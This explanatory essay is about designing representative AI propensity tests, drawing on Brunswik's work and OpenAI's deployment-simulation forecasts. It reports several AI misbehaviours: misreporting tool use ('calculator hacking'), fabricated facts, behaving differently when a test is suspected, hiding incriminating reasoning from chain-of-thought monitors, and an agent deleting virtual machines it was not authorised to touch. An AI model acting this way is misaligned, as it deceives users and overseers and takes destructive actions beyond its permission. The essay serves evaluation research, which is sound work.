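# Making AI behaviour tests representative of future deployments that have no usage data

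## What does it mean for a test to represent a deployment?

Companies that build AI models test them before release and use the results to predict how the models will behave once customers have them. Some tests measure ability, such as whether a model can write working software or solve a chemistry problem. Others, called propensity evaluations, measure what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. A propensity evaluation is a fair guide to behaviour in deployment (people's real use of the model) if the situations in the test resemble those in the deployment, but it may be no guide at all if they differ in a way that affects what the model does. A situation here means everything the model faces when it acts: the task, the instructions, its tools and permissions, the oversight it works under, and whatever has already happened in the run.

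The psychologist Egon Brunswik addressed a version of this problem in the 1940s with a rule he called representative design. Under this rule, you sample test situations from the environment you want to generalise to, or at least preserve that environment's structure. Testers can do this for a chatbot already in use because they have records of its conversations, but they have no such records for a deployment that does not exist yet.

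### Ability and tendency

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks to raise productivity. The system finds the best allocation when age and gender play no part in the problem, but hands out responsibilities unfairly when they do. A capability test would leave out ages and genders and record a pass, whereas a propensity test would include them and count how often the allocation changed.

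Tests of capability and tests of tendency need different evidence. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something, and the tester may use any prompt that produces it. A tendency is a frequency across some set of situations. A model might be scrupulous in 99 situations out of 100 and reckless in the last, so its score would depend on how many of each sort the tester included. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise current tests for reducing a tendency to a single number that changes with the mix of situations. They add that many test items ask "what would you do?" with nothing at stake. Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for watching it act. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites earlier studies in which stated preferences often diverge from behaviour, both in language models and in people.

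### Many people, few situations

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) complained that psychologists took care over the number and choice of people in their experiments but hardly any over the situations. His examples came mostly from studies of whether people can judge intelligence from a face. Pintner (1918) used 63 judges and 12 photographs, and Gaskill, Fenton and Porter (1927) used 274 judges but only 12 children for them to judge. The most extreme example was a newspaper account of a crowd that failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal, with only those two men on the stage. Such results can support a claim about judges, because there were many of them, but almost none about faces. Brunswik suspected that psychologists should have put their effort into sampling situations instead, since people are probably more alike than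 situations are.

He also objected to the way experimenters built the few situations they used. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains his objection to the standard laboratory method, which he called systematic design. In this method, experimenters vary one or a few factors and hold everything else constant. If an observer judges the sizes of objects that all stand at the same distance, for example, the larger object always throws the larger image on the retina, so nobody can tell whether the observer is responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. A more elaborate version, factorial design, combines every level of each factor with every level of the others, equally often. This removes the correlations that the factors have in nature, and it can produce combinations that never occur there.

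Designers of medical test cases still face this problem. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, which concerns tests of symptom-checking apps, notes that older people have a higher risk of certain diseases, and that varying age independently of everything else tends to remove this link. The same would happen if someone testing an AI agent wrote equal numbers of cases for each combination of high or low stakes and close or absent oversight. Half of the high-stakes cases would then have no oversight, whereas a real company might watch its high-stakes work most closely.

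Brunswik demonstrated the alternative he wanted in a 1944 study. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a university student through her daily routine, stopping her at random moments to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, its distance, and its apparent size in her field of view. The experimenter then took the actual measurements. The student's own attention therefore selected the objects, rather than the experimenter. Brunswik counted 174 situations (Dhami and colleagues give 180) and analysed the 93 in which the object stood at right angles to her line of sight. The objects' sizes ranged over a factor of about 100,000, and her estimates correlated with them at about .99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Brunswik admitted that some of this comes from the enormous range, since an occasional error of 200 or 300 per cent barely lowers such a correlation.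 For objects larger than ten centimetres, the correlation was still .95.

This let him say how well the student judged size across her own daily surroundings, which hand-picked laboratory objects would not have allowed. He could say much less about other people, because only the student and, as a check, the experimenter made estimates. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, describes the method as rotating the usual data table by 90 degrees, so that it covers many situations but only a few people, or even one. A developer with a new model to release is in much the same position, because they need to know how a single subject, the model, behaves across a great many situations.

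The study had a weakness that also applies to AI tests. Dhami and colleagues note that Brunswik conceded he had not precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling. The objects in it were those one person attended to, so her habits and interests partly determined what the population contained. An AI agent likewise helps shape its own environment. A model that tends to take shortcuts early in a task will later face situations that a more careful model seldom meets, such as a half-broken program with a deadline near.

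### Whether the choice of situations changes the result

Careful sampling matters because careless sampling can give different answers. The best evidence for this concerns overconfidence, which is itself a tendency. Psychologists had long found that people overrate their own knowledge. A typical question asks which of two cities has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore, and how sure the person is. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that experimenters had been choosing too many questions in which a sensible clue misleads. For example, Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports, but Baltimore was the larger city. So they ran one set of questions selected in the usual way and another drawn at random from German cities. Dhami and colleagues report that people given the selected questions were right 52.9% of the time and 66.7% confident on average. With the random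 questions, they were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident, and the overconfidence disappeared.

Hoffrage worked on both the experiment and the review that reports it, but Peter Juslin and colleagues obtained the same result independently. Juslin, Winman and Olsson later surveyed 130 data sets and found that overconfidence was close to zero, on average, when the questions were representative, even after allowing for their difficulty. Researchers had reported overconfidence as a trait of the human mind, but a good part of what they measured came from how they chose their questions. Tests of AI models' tendencies could be distorted in the same way.

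Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and artificial cases. Six reported differences and three reported none. In one of the six, livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven features when rating pigs from written descriptions, and fewer than three when rating pigs from photographs. But the experts saw 64 descriptions and only eight photographs, and a statistical test will detect fewer features with eight cases even if the experts use just as many. In another of the six, on students choosing cars, the weights differed but both sets of weights predicted new choices equally well. Unrepresentative situations can therefore badly distort a measured tendency, but they do not always do so, and the researchers could not have known from the artificial results alone whether those results were distorted.

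Even so, few psychologists adopted the method. Brunswik called it a formidable task in practice, and his contemporaries mostly ignored it or met it with hostility. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of human judgment by researchers who cited Brunswik or his school. The researchers presented real cases in 32 of the studies and made cases up in the other 42. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond had allowed invented cases so long as they kept the statistical make-up of the real ones. Yet 33 of those 42 studies used a factorial design, which destroys that make-up, and none of the 33 screened out unrealistic combinations. These researchers believed in representative design and had an existing environment to consult.

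### What a sample entitles one to claim

Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, reduced the doctrine to a rule of inference that one may generalise results "only to those circumstances or objects that have been sampled." Pollsters readily accept this rule for voters. Experimental psychologists objected that situations are difficult or impossible to sample, and that they did not want to generalise beyond the laboratory anyway. Hammond thought computers and recordings would gradually solve the sampling problem, but he saw an impasse over the second objection.

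Nobody can apply the rule literally, because no two conversations with a chatbot are identical, so tomorrow's are never among those already sampled. Testers instead sample kinds of situation, and they need some theory of which features make two situations the same kind. Hammond likewise said that an experimenter must name the variables that would critically change the result if ignored. For an AI agent, these might include its permissions and how long it has been working, but probably not the font of the user's email. Every claim that a test is representative depends on a list like this, even if nobody has written it down.

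Discussions of the subject often use another of Brunswik's terms, "ecological validity", mostly in a sense he did not intend. He meant how informative a cue in an environment is about the thing it indicates, not how good an experiment is. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of judging a stranger's age, where the ecological validity of a visible cue is its correlation with the person's actual age. Brunswik quoted tentative values for distance cues in magazine photographs, from unpublished work by Stanford Seidner. Height in the picture correlated with real distance at about .6, the number of items in between at about .4, and brightness at about .2.

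Today the phrase usually means that an experiment resembles real life. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) shows that researchers use it loosely, seldom saying what they mean by it or how they judged a given study. The paper advises researchers to drop the appeal to "the real world" and name the particular setting they want to know about. That seems right for AI tests too, because a tester can call almost any well-written scenario "realistic". A scenario can be lifelike in every detail and still be of a kind that comes up once in a million runs, or that belongs to a different deployment.

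### The arithmetic of a misbehaviour rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will misbehave in a certain deployment. The expected rate is a weighted average:

expected misbehaviour rate = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × misbehaviour rate in that situation)

The misbehaviour rate within a situation is itself a probability, because a model given the same input twice may act differently. An estimate of the overall rate can be wrong because of an error in either this probability or the estimated frequency of the situation.

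A hypothetical coding agent misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 10% of blocked tasks, where it lacks a permission but could find a way around the restriction. The tester's sample contains 99% ordinary tasks and 1% blocked ones, so the expected misbehaviour rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. In the deployment, 20% of tasks are blocked, so the rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%. The test underestimates the rate by a factor of about ten because its mix of tasks differs from the deployment's, even though the agent behaves the same way in each kind of task.

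Now suppose the tester gets the shares right, at four to one, but the blocked tasks in the test are short and a little artificial, and the model misbehaves in only 1% of them. The estimate is then 0.28%, while the true rate is still about 2.1%. Even a perfect forecast of how people will use the agent would not have prevented this error, because it comes from test tasks that don't closely reproduce the real ones.

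The probabilities in the formula make up the target distribution, which describes the situations a model will meet in the deployment and how often each occurs. The support of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives more than zero probability. Two distributions can have the same support but very different weights, as in the example of the blocked tasks. A tester who learned the true shares could correct that estimate by reweighting the existing results, without running new tests. Reweighting can't account for situations in the deployment that are outside the support of the test. If 5% of the agent's work is of a kind the test never contained, and the agent misbehaves in 30% of that work, the reweighted estimate will miss 1.5 percentage points of the overall rate of misbehaviour.

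A test can depend less on its mix of situations if it measures a trait and predicts behaviour from that. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a position on a scale, and give each test item a band on the same scale within which a model is likely to do well. For example, a model that likes red must pick the pot with more money in it. When the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, so the band is narrow. With $200 in the blue pot, the model can like red much more and still choose well. The traits they estimated on one set of items predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and predictions improved when they added capabilities. This is encouraging, though they built the items as easy multiple-choice questions, and the four traits were colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to give opinions on unfamiliar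 subjects. It is an open question how far such scores carry over to an agent on its third day of work. Even a perfect trait score would give only the misbehaviour rate within each situation, so somebody would still have to estimate how often each situation comes up.

### A deployment with no records

With random sampling, the tester never has to write down the target distribution. Brunswik interrupted the student at random, so common objects in her life turned up often and rare ones seldom, and he didn't need a list of the objects and their probabilities. A company with usage data, meaning records of what users and agents did in a deployment, can do the same by drawing past conversations at random. It can then use the average misbehaviour in the sample to estimate the rate for that deployment without guessing any probabilities.

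An anticipated deployment has no usage records to sample from. Nobody has yet used the model in that way, so the probabilities of different situations are unknown. Some of the situations have never occurred, so no existing record covers them, and the model's misbehaviour rate in them is unknown too. Read strictly, Hammond's rule would forbid any conclusion about such a deployment, but the developer has to decide whether to go ahead before the records exist.

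Three anticipated deployments show the range of the difficulty. The first is longer autonomy, where an agent that used to work for an hour between human messages works alone for days or weeks and reaches points in a task that no earlier run reached. The second is new permissions, where an agent that could only propose payments or changes to a live system can now make them, so mistakes that a person used to catch take effect. The third is AI-run research, where AI systems choose the experiments, run them and judge the results with little human direction, and much of what each system encounters is the work of other AI systems.

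## How well does current traffic predict how the next model will behave?

A company with usage data from one model can forecast how its next model will behave, as long as people keep using the product in much the same way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran the most thorough test of this idea in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed real ChatGPT conversations with newer models and checked the resulting forecasts against how those models behaved after release. They call the method deployment simulation. It resembles Brunswik's random interruptions of the student, but it samples a chatbot's conversations instead of moments in her day.

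### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
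4. Add anything important to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and grade the replies. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The comparison in the last step checks whether the list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close each forecast rate was to the real one.

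The candidate writes only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote any earlier replies in the prefix, so the conversation might have gone differently if the candidate had written them. This is a mild form of the problem in Brunswik's study, where the subject partly determined which situations came up. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

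The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive deployments: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and any use by OpenAI's staff or through ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, or the API that other companies build on. The forecasts therefore apply only to this filtered part of ChatGPT use.

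The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven concerned harmful or disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers registered them before seeing the outcomes, whereas those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

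### Forecasting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. The other forecast assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was under the previous model.

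The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Each case is one kind of disallowed content at one release, because the challenging prompts cover only disallowed content. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right about the direction of 84% of changes that large.

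This suggests that a random sample of ordinary traffic is a better guide to change than a set of challenging prompts. But there are only 13 cases, and only four come from GPT-5.4. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model produced a violation on those prompts and the researchers counted the resulting tie as a miss. If smaller changes are included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 for ordinary traffic against 16 of 27 for the challenging prompts.

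### Forecasting the rate

A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how common each problem will be. Williams and colleagues measure the error in a forecast rate as a ratio:

multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5× and worst errors that can be roughly ten times larger.

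Forecast and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. As with the student's estimates of size, some of this correlation comes from the wide range of rates. Under GPT-5.4, fabricated facts were about 150 times as common as remarks about being in a test, so any forecast that ranks common problems above rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about .88 for the simulation and .87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

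The test that the researchers had registered was stricter. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour probability *p*, and the graders then find *K* cases in *N* real replies, its score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The result therefore doesn't support the researchers' expectation that the simulation would predict better.

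Some of the categories help to explain this result. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

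The simulation did very well on lying about tools, which roughly tripled, and badly on fabricated facts, which it predicted would halve. The score gives most weight to common problems, so these two results almost cancel out. Calculator hacking is rarer and counted for less, although its forecast had the largest error in the study. This is when the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

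The paper gives two reasons for the overall result. Many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the assumption of no change was hard to beat. The simulation also had a fixed bias, which reduced its accuracy most where the real rate stayed about the same. It had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9.

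The first of these figures is encouraging, but a developer can't use it directly because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. When the simulation shows a large increase, the developer has to ask whether the new model is worse or the simulation is inaccurate. To reduce this doubt, OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which largely cancels any bias common to both.

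The simulation also estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better than it was. Before that correction, the *p*-value against the previous rates was 0.20.

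### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment detected it even though nobody had written a test for it, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. However, this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they checked.

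OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 replies. The conclusion assumes that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times, but OpenAI did not test this assumption directly. In its summary, OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

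### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because testers replay conversations that don't represent future traffic, which is the error in frequency from the previous section. It can also be wrong because they don't replay the conversations faithfully, which is the error in misbehaviour rate.

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could measure the two errors separately. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations both matched the real deployment, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay environment or from chance. To measure the effect of the conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment with its replies to prefixes from its own, in the same environment.

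Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools also caused problems, because a web search today may not return what it returned last month.

This is encouraging for anyone forecasting a chatbot's behaviour from its predecessor, because engineers can fix a replay environment. But it is weak evidence about distribution shift in general. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product, and the researchers sampled their conversations at most a few months apart, so the shift was small. They also measured it in the faulty environment. If the replay suppressed calculator hacking whatever the user asked, a change in what users asked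 would have made little difference there, even if it mattered a lot in real use. The two errors can also partly cancel, so the forecast's error may be smaller than either of them.

Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. For the typical category, rates varied more within one deployment than they changed from one model to the next, but the reverse was true for the most variable categories. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused the drift. The researchers sampled from long stretches of past traffic, but now think the most recent traffic would probably have worked better.

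### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can distort a propensity evaluation if the model behaves better when tested. Replayed conversations trigger it much less often than invented ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including coding tasks and mathematics questions, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

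The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. The researchers looked separately for "metagaming", reasoning about oversight or grading, and found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replays and 62% of the scheming tests.

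Oddly, both kinds of reasoning were rarer in the replays than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that models suspect a test when they meet tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since they last read it. Replays without simulated tools would contain fewer such surprises. If this explains the difference, the replays may also have left out situations in which models misbehave.

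The replays look real because real people wrote the prompts. Testers lose this advantage when they have to invent situations for a deployment that has no users.

### Forecasts from older chats

WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, can be used to measure how much worse a forecast gets when the traffic is out of date. Its creators collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of them at random and regenerated the last reply in each with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

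With the old chats, the average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× with recent ChatGPT traffic. The researchers used the old chats to predict which of two models would misbehave more and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So using chats that were two or three years old made the forecasts worse but still useful, at least for seeing roughly which problems were common.

Forecast accuracy varies widely between kinds of misbehaviour, which the average doesn't show. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. In the six categories that seemed closest to agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting whether a task was finished, they found errors about 37 times larger than in the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the modest averages in the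 main study, and a raw ratio can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero. Forecasts for these six categories were also significantly worse on a second measure that allows for rare events, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The pattern is unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Hardly any showed an agent working through a long task with tools. The chats were a fair sample of how people used a chatbot in 2023, but they contained few situations in which an agent might lie about a tool.

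Even so, the old chats elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those messages. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new model's behaviour if they already contain what triggers it. Here the trigger was presumably a question involving arithmetic, and people were asking chatbots such questions well before GPT-5.1.

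The rise from 1.75× to 2.44× combines the effects of older prompts, different people and a different service. WildChat's users were volunteers who knew that strangers might read their chats, and they reached the models through Hugging Face, a site used mainly by AI developers. Replaying OpenAI's own traffic from 2023 would be a better test of the effect of age.

WildChat appeals mainly because researchers outside the company can use it. These researchers usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which the graders rely on to spot dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but that difference could be due to chance.

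Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of .97). Behaviour in everyday chats may predict behaviour when the stakes are high, or the Petri ranking may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

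### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests, and each result depends on the state of systems that have since changed. Testers could connect the new model to the live systems, but then it might cause the harm they want to forecast, such as leaking data or deleting something, during the test.

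Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model play the part of the tools. They worked with about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI's own employees, all from a period when GPT-5.4 was the agent, and used them to simulate GPT-5.5. They gave the model that imitates the tools four kinds of help:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical answer;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands that needed nothing from outside;
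- a searchable database of past tool calls and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. The simulated one passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. The instructions for both the imitator and the judge had been refined over eight rounds.

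Even when continuations look real, the agent may misbehave more or less often in them than in real use, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI says the resulting rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is a useful check on the environment but the easiest case, because a model repeating its own task will often make the same calls and can receive the recorded answers. Williams and colleagues say the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

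OpenAI has kept using the method for its internal coding agents. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misalignment was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, actions at level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models. OpenAI later defined that level as behaviour a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to.

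The best evidence so far that such forecasts hold for agents comes from the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

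One reason for caution about this success is that some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an unfinished version of Sol, so the forecast did not rest on the old model's traffic alone. In effect, OpenAI had already begun a limited deployment. Another is that the simulation was easier to spot than before, passing as real 42% of the time. For ChatGPT, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, so it did not complete the fifth step of the method for that release.

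The graders add another uncertainty because they look for dishonest or harmful intent in the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it may not apply to ordinary coding. Still, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its chain of thought reveals less.

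### Access that no earlier model had

Every result so far comes from a deployment that closely resembled the previous one. Williams and colleagues say their findings are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning changes in what a model can access or do. New tools, new applications or even a major news event could make old conversations poor predictors of new ones.

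The records of the agent with new permission to make payments contain only requests for draft payments and the drafts it wrote. Testers who replay those requests with a new model will learn how often it writes a bad draft, but not whether it would pay an invoice that looks slightly wrong when a deadline is close, because the records come from agents that couldn't make payments.

The testers could add a payment tool to the replay, but they would then be constructing situations rather than sampling them. They would have to make up the bank's responses, since the database of past tool calls has no payments in it. The requests would also come from people who knew that someone would check the draft. Once the agent can pay, those people may ask for different things and check less.

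Longer runs cause a similar problem, because a prefix can take the new agent only as far as some earlier agent got.

More data would help with some rare events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias. They add that this would not be enough if new access creates risks that old prefixes don't bring out. Those situations lie outside the support of the old traffic, so the company could replay ten times as many requests for draft payments and still never see the agent send one.

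## How does use change over time, and how far can the trend be projected?

A company has no usage data to replay from a future deployment, but it can track how use of its current one is changing and project the trend forward. If an agent's longest runs lasted 20 minutes in autumn and 40 in winter, testers might prepare for 80-minute runs by spring. Whether this works depends on what is changing.

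Known situations may become more or less common, as when customers ask a coding agent for fewer bug fixes and more new programs. Users may also behave differently in the same situation. For example, someone who used to read an agent's commands before approving them may now approve them unread. Finally, new kinds of situations may appear, such as when an agent becomes able to pay an invoice itself.

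The company can track shifts in frequency and in users' habits by counting events such as repairs or unread approvals in its logs each month. It can't find a trend this way for a new kind of situation, because the count is zero until the first time it happens. If the logs show no payments by an agent for twelve months, the company can't tell from them whether there will be none next year or a million.

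### What the logs of one agent contain

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most detailed public figures. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls made through the API that other companies use to build on its Claude models. It measures run length as the duration of a turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

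The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026. A random sample of 1,000 turns would contain about one that long, so testers interested in long turns have to oversample them and then weight the results by how rare those turns are.

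Users' habits varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. A test in which a person approves every action would therefore represent new users better than experienced ones.

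The rise from 20% to 40% is not a reliable forecast. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The overall auto-approval rate also depends on how many users are new. Suppose beginners auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If rapid growth cuts experienced users' share of sessions from half to a quarter, the overall rate falls from 30% to 25%, even if every user is becoming more trusting.

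Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Claude labelled only 0.8% of actions as irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). Programmers can usually test a change and undo it, so it would be rash to assume the same rate for agents in finance or medicine.

The published data also leave out groups of tasks that only a few customers perform. A new kind of use starts with a few customers, so it is missing from the data when forecasters would most want to see it. The logs contain some hints of where new situations will begin. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access, and 11% of the time to get approval before acting. With wider permissions, those runs might have continued. Testers could use these moments as starting points for tests, but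 they would still have to find out what the agent does next.

Changes in the mix of work are easier to follow. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. A tester with a misbehaviour rate for each kind of work could reweight the rates to match the new shares, and could reasonably project the shares a little further. They couldn't project far, because a straight line through the figures for fixing code reaches zero in December 2026.

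The categories can also hide new situations. The classifier put every session into one of nine kinds of work, so anything new was counted under an existing kind. "Operating software" could cover both restarting a test server and changing a bank's live system.

### A line drawn in early January

In early January 2026, anyone projecting the length of the longest turns had about three months of steady growth to work from. They might have assumed that the 99.9th percentile would keep growing by the same number of minutes each month, or by the same percentage. The table shows both projections, calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures of 25 and 45 minutes, about 99 days apart.

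| Date | Same minutes each month | Same percentage each month | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | 53 minutes | 57 minutes | about 42 minutes |
| Late April 2026 | 67 minutes | 86 minutes | about 90 minutes, on a different measure |
| Early January 2027 | 2 hours | 6.5 hours | not yet known |

Both projections failed within six weeks, because the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Assuming no change would have given 45 minutes, which was closer than either projection. That assumption was also hard to improve on when OpenAI forecast misbehaviour rates for ChatGPT.

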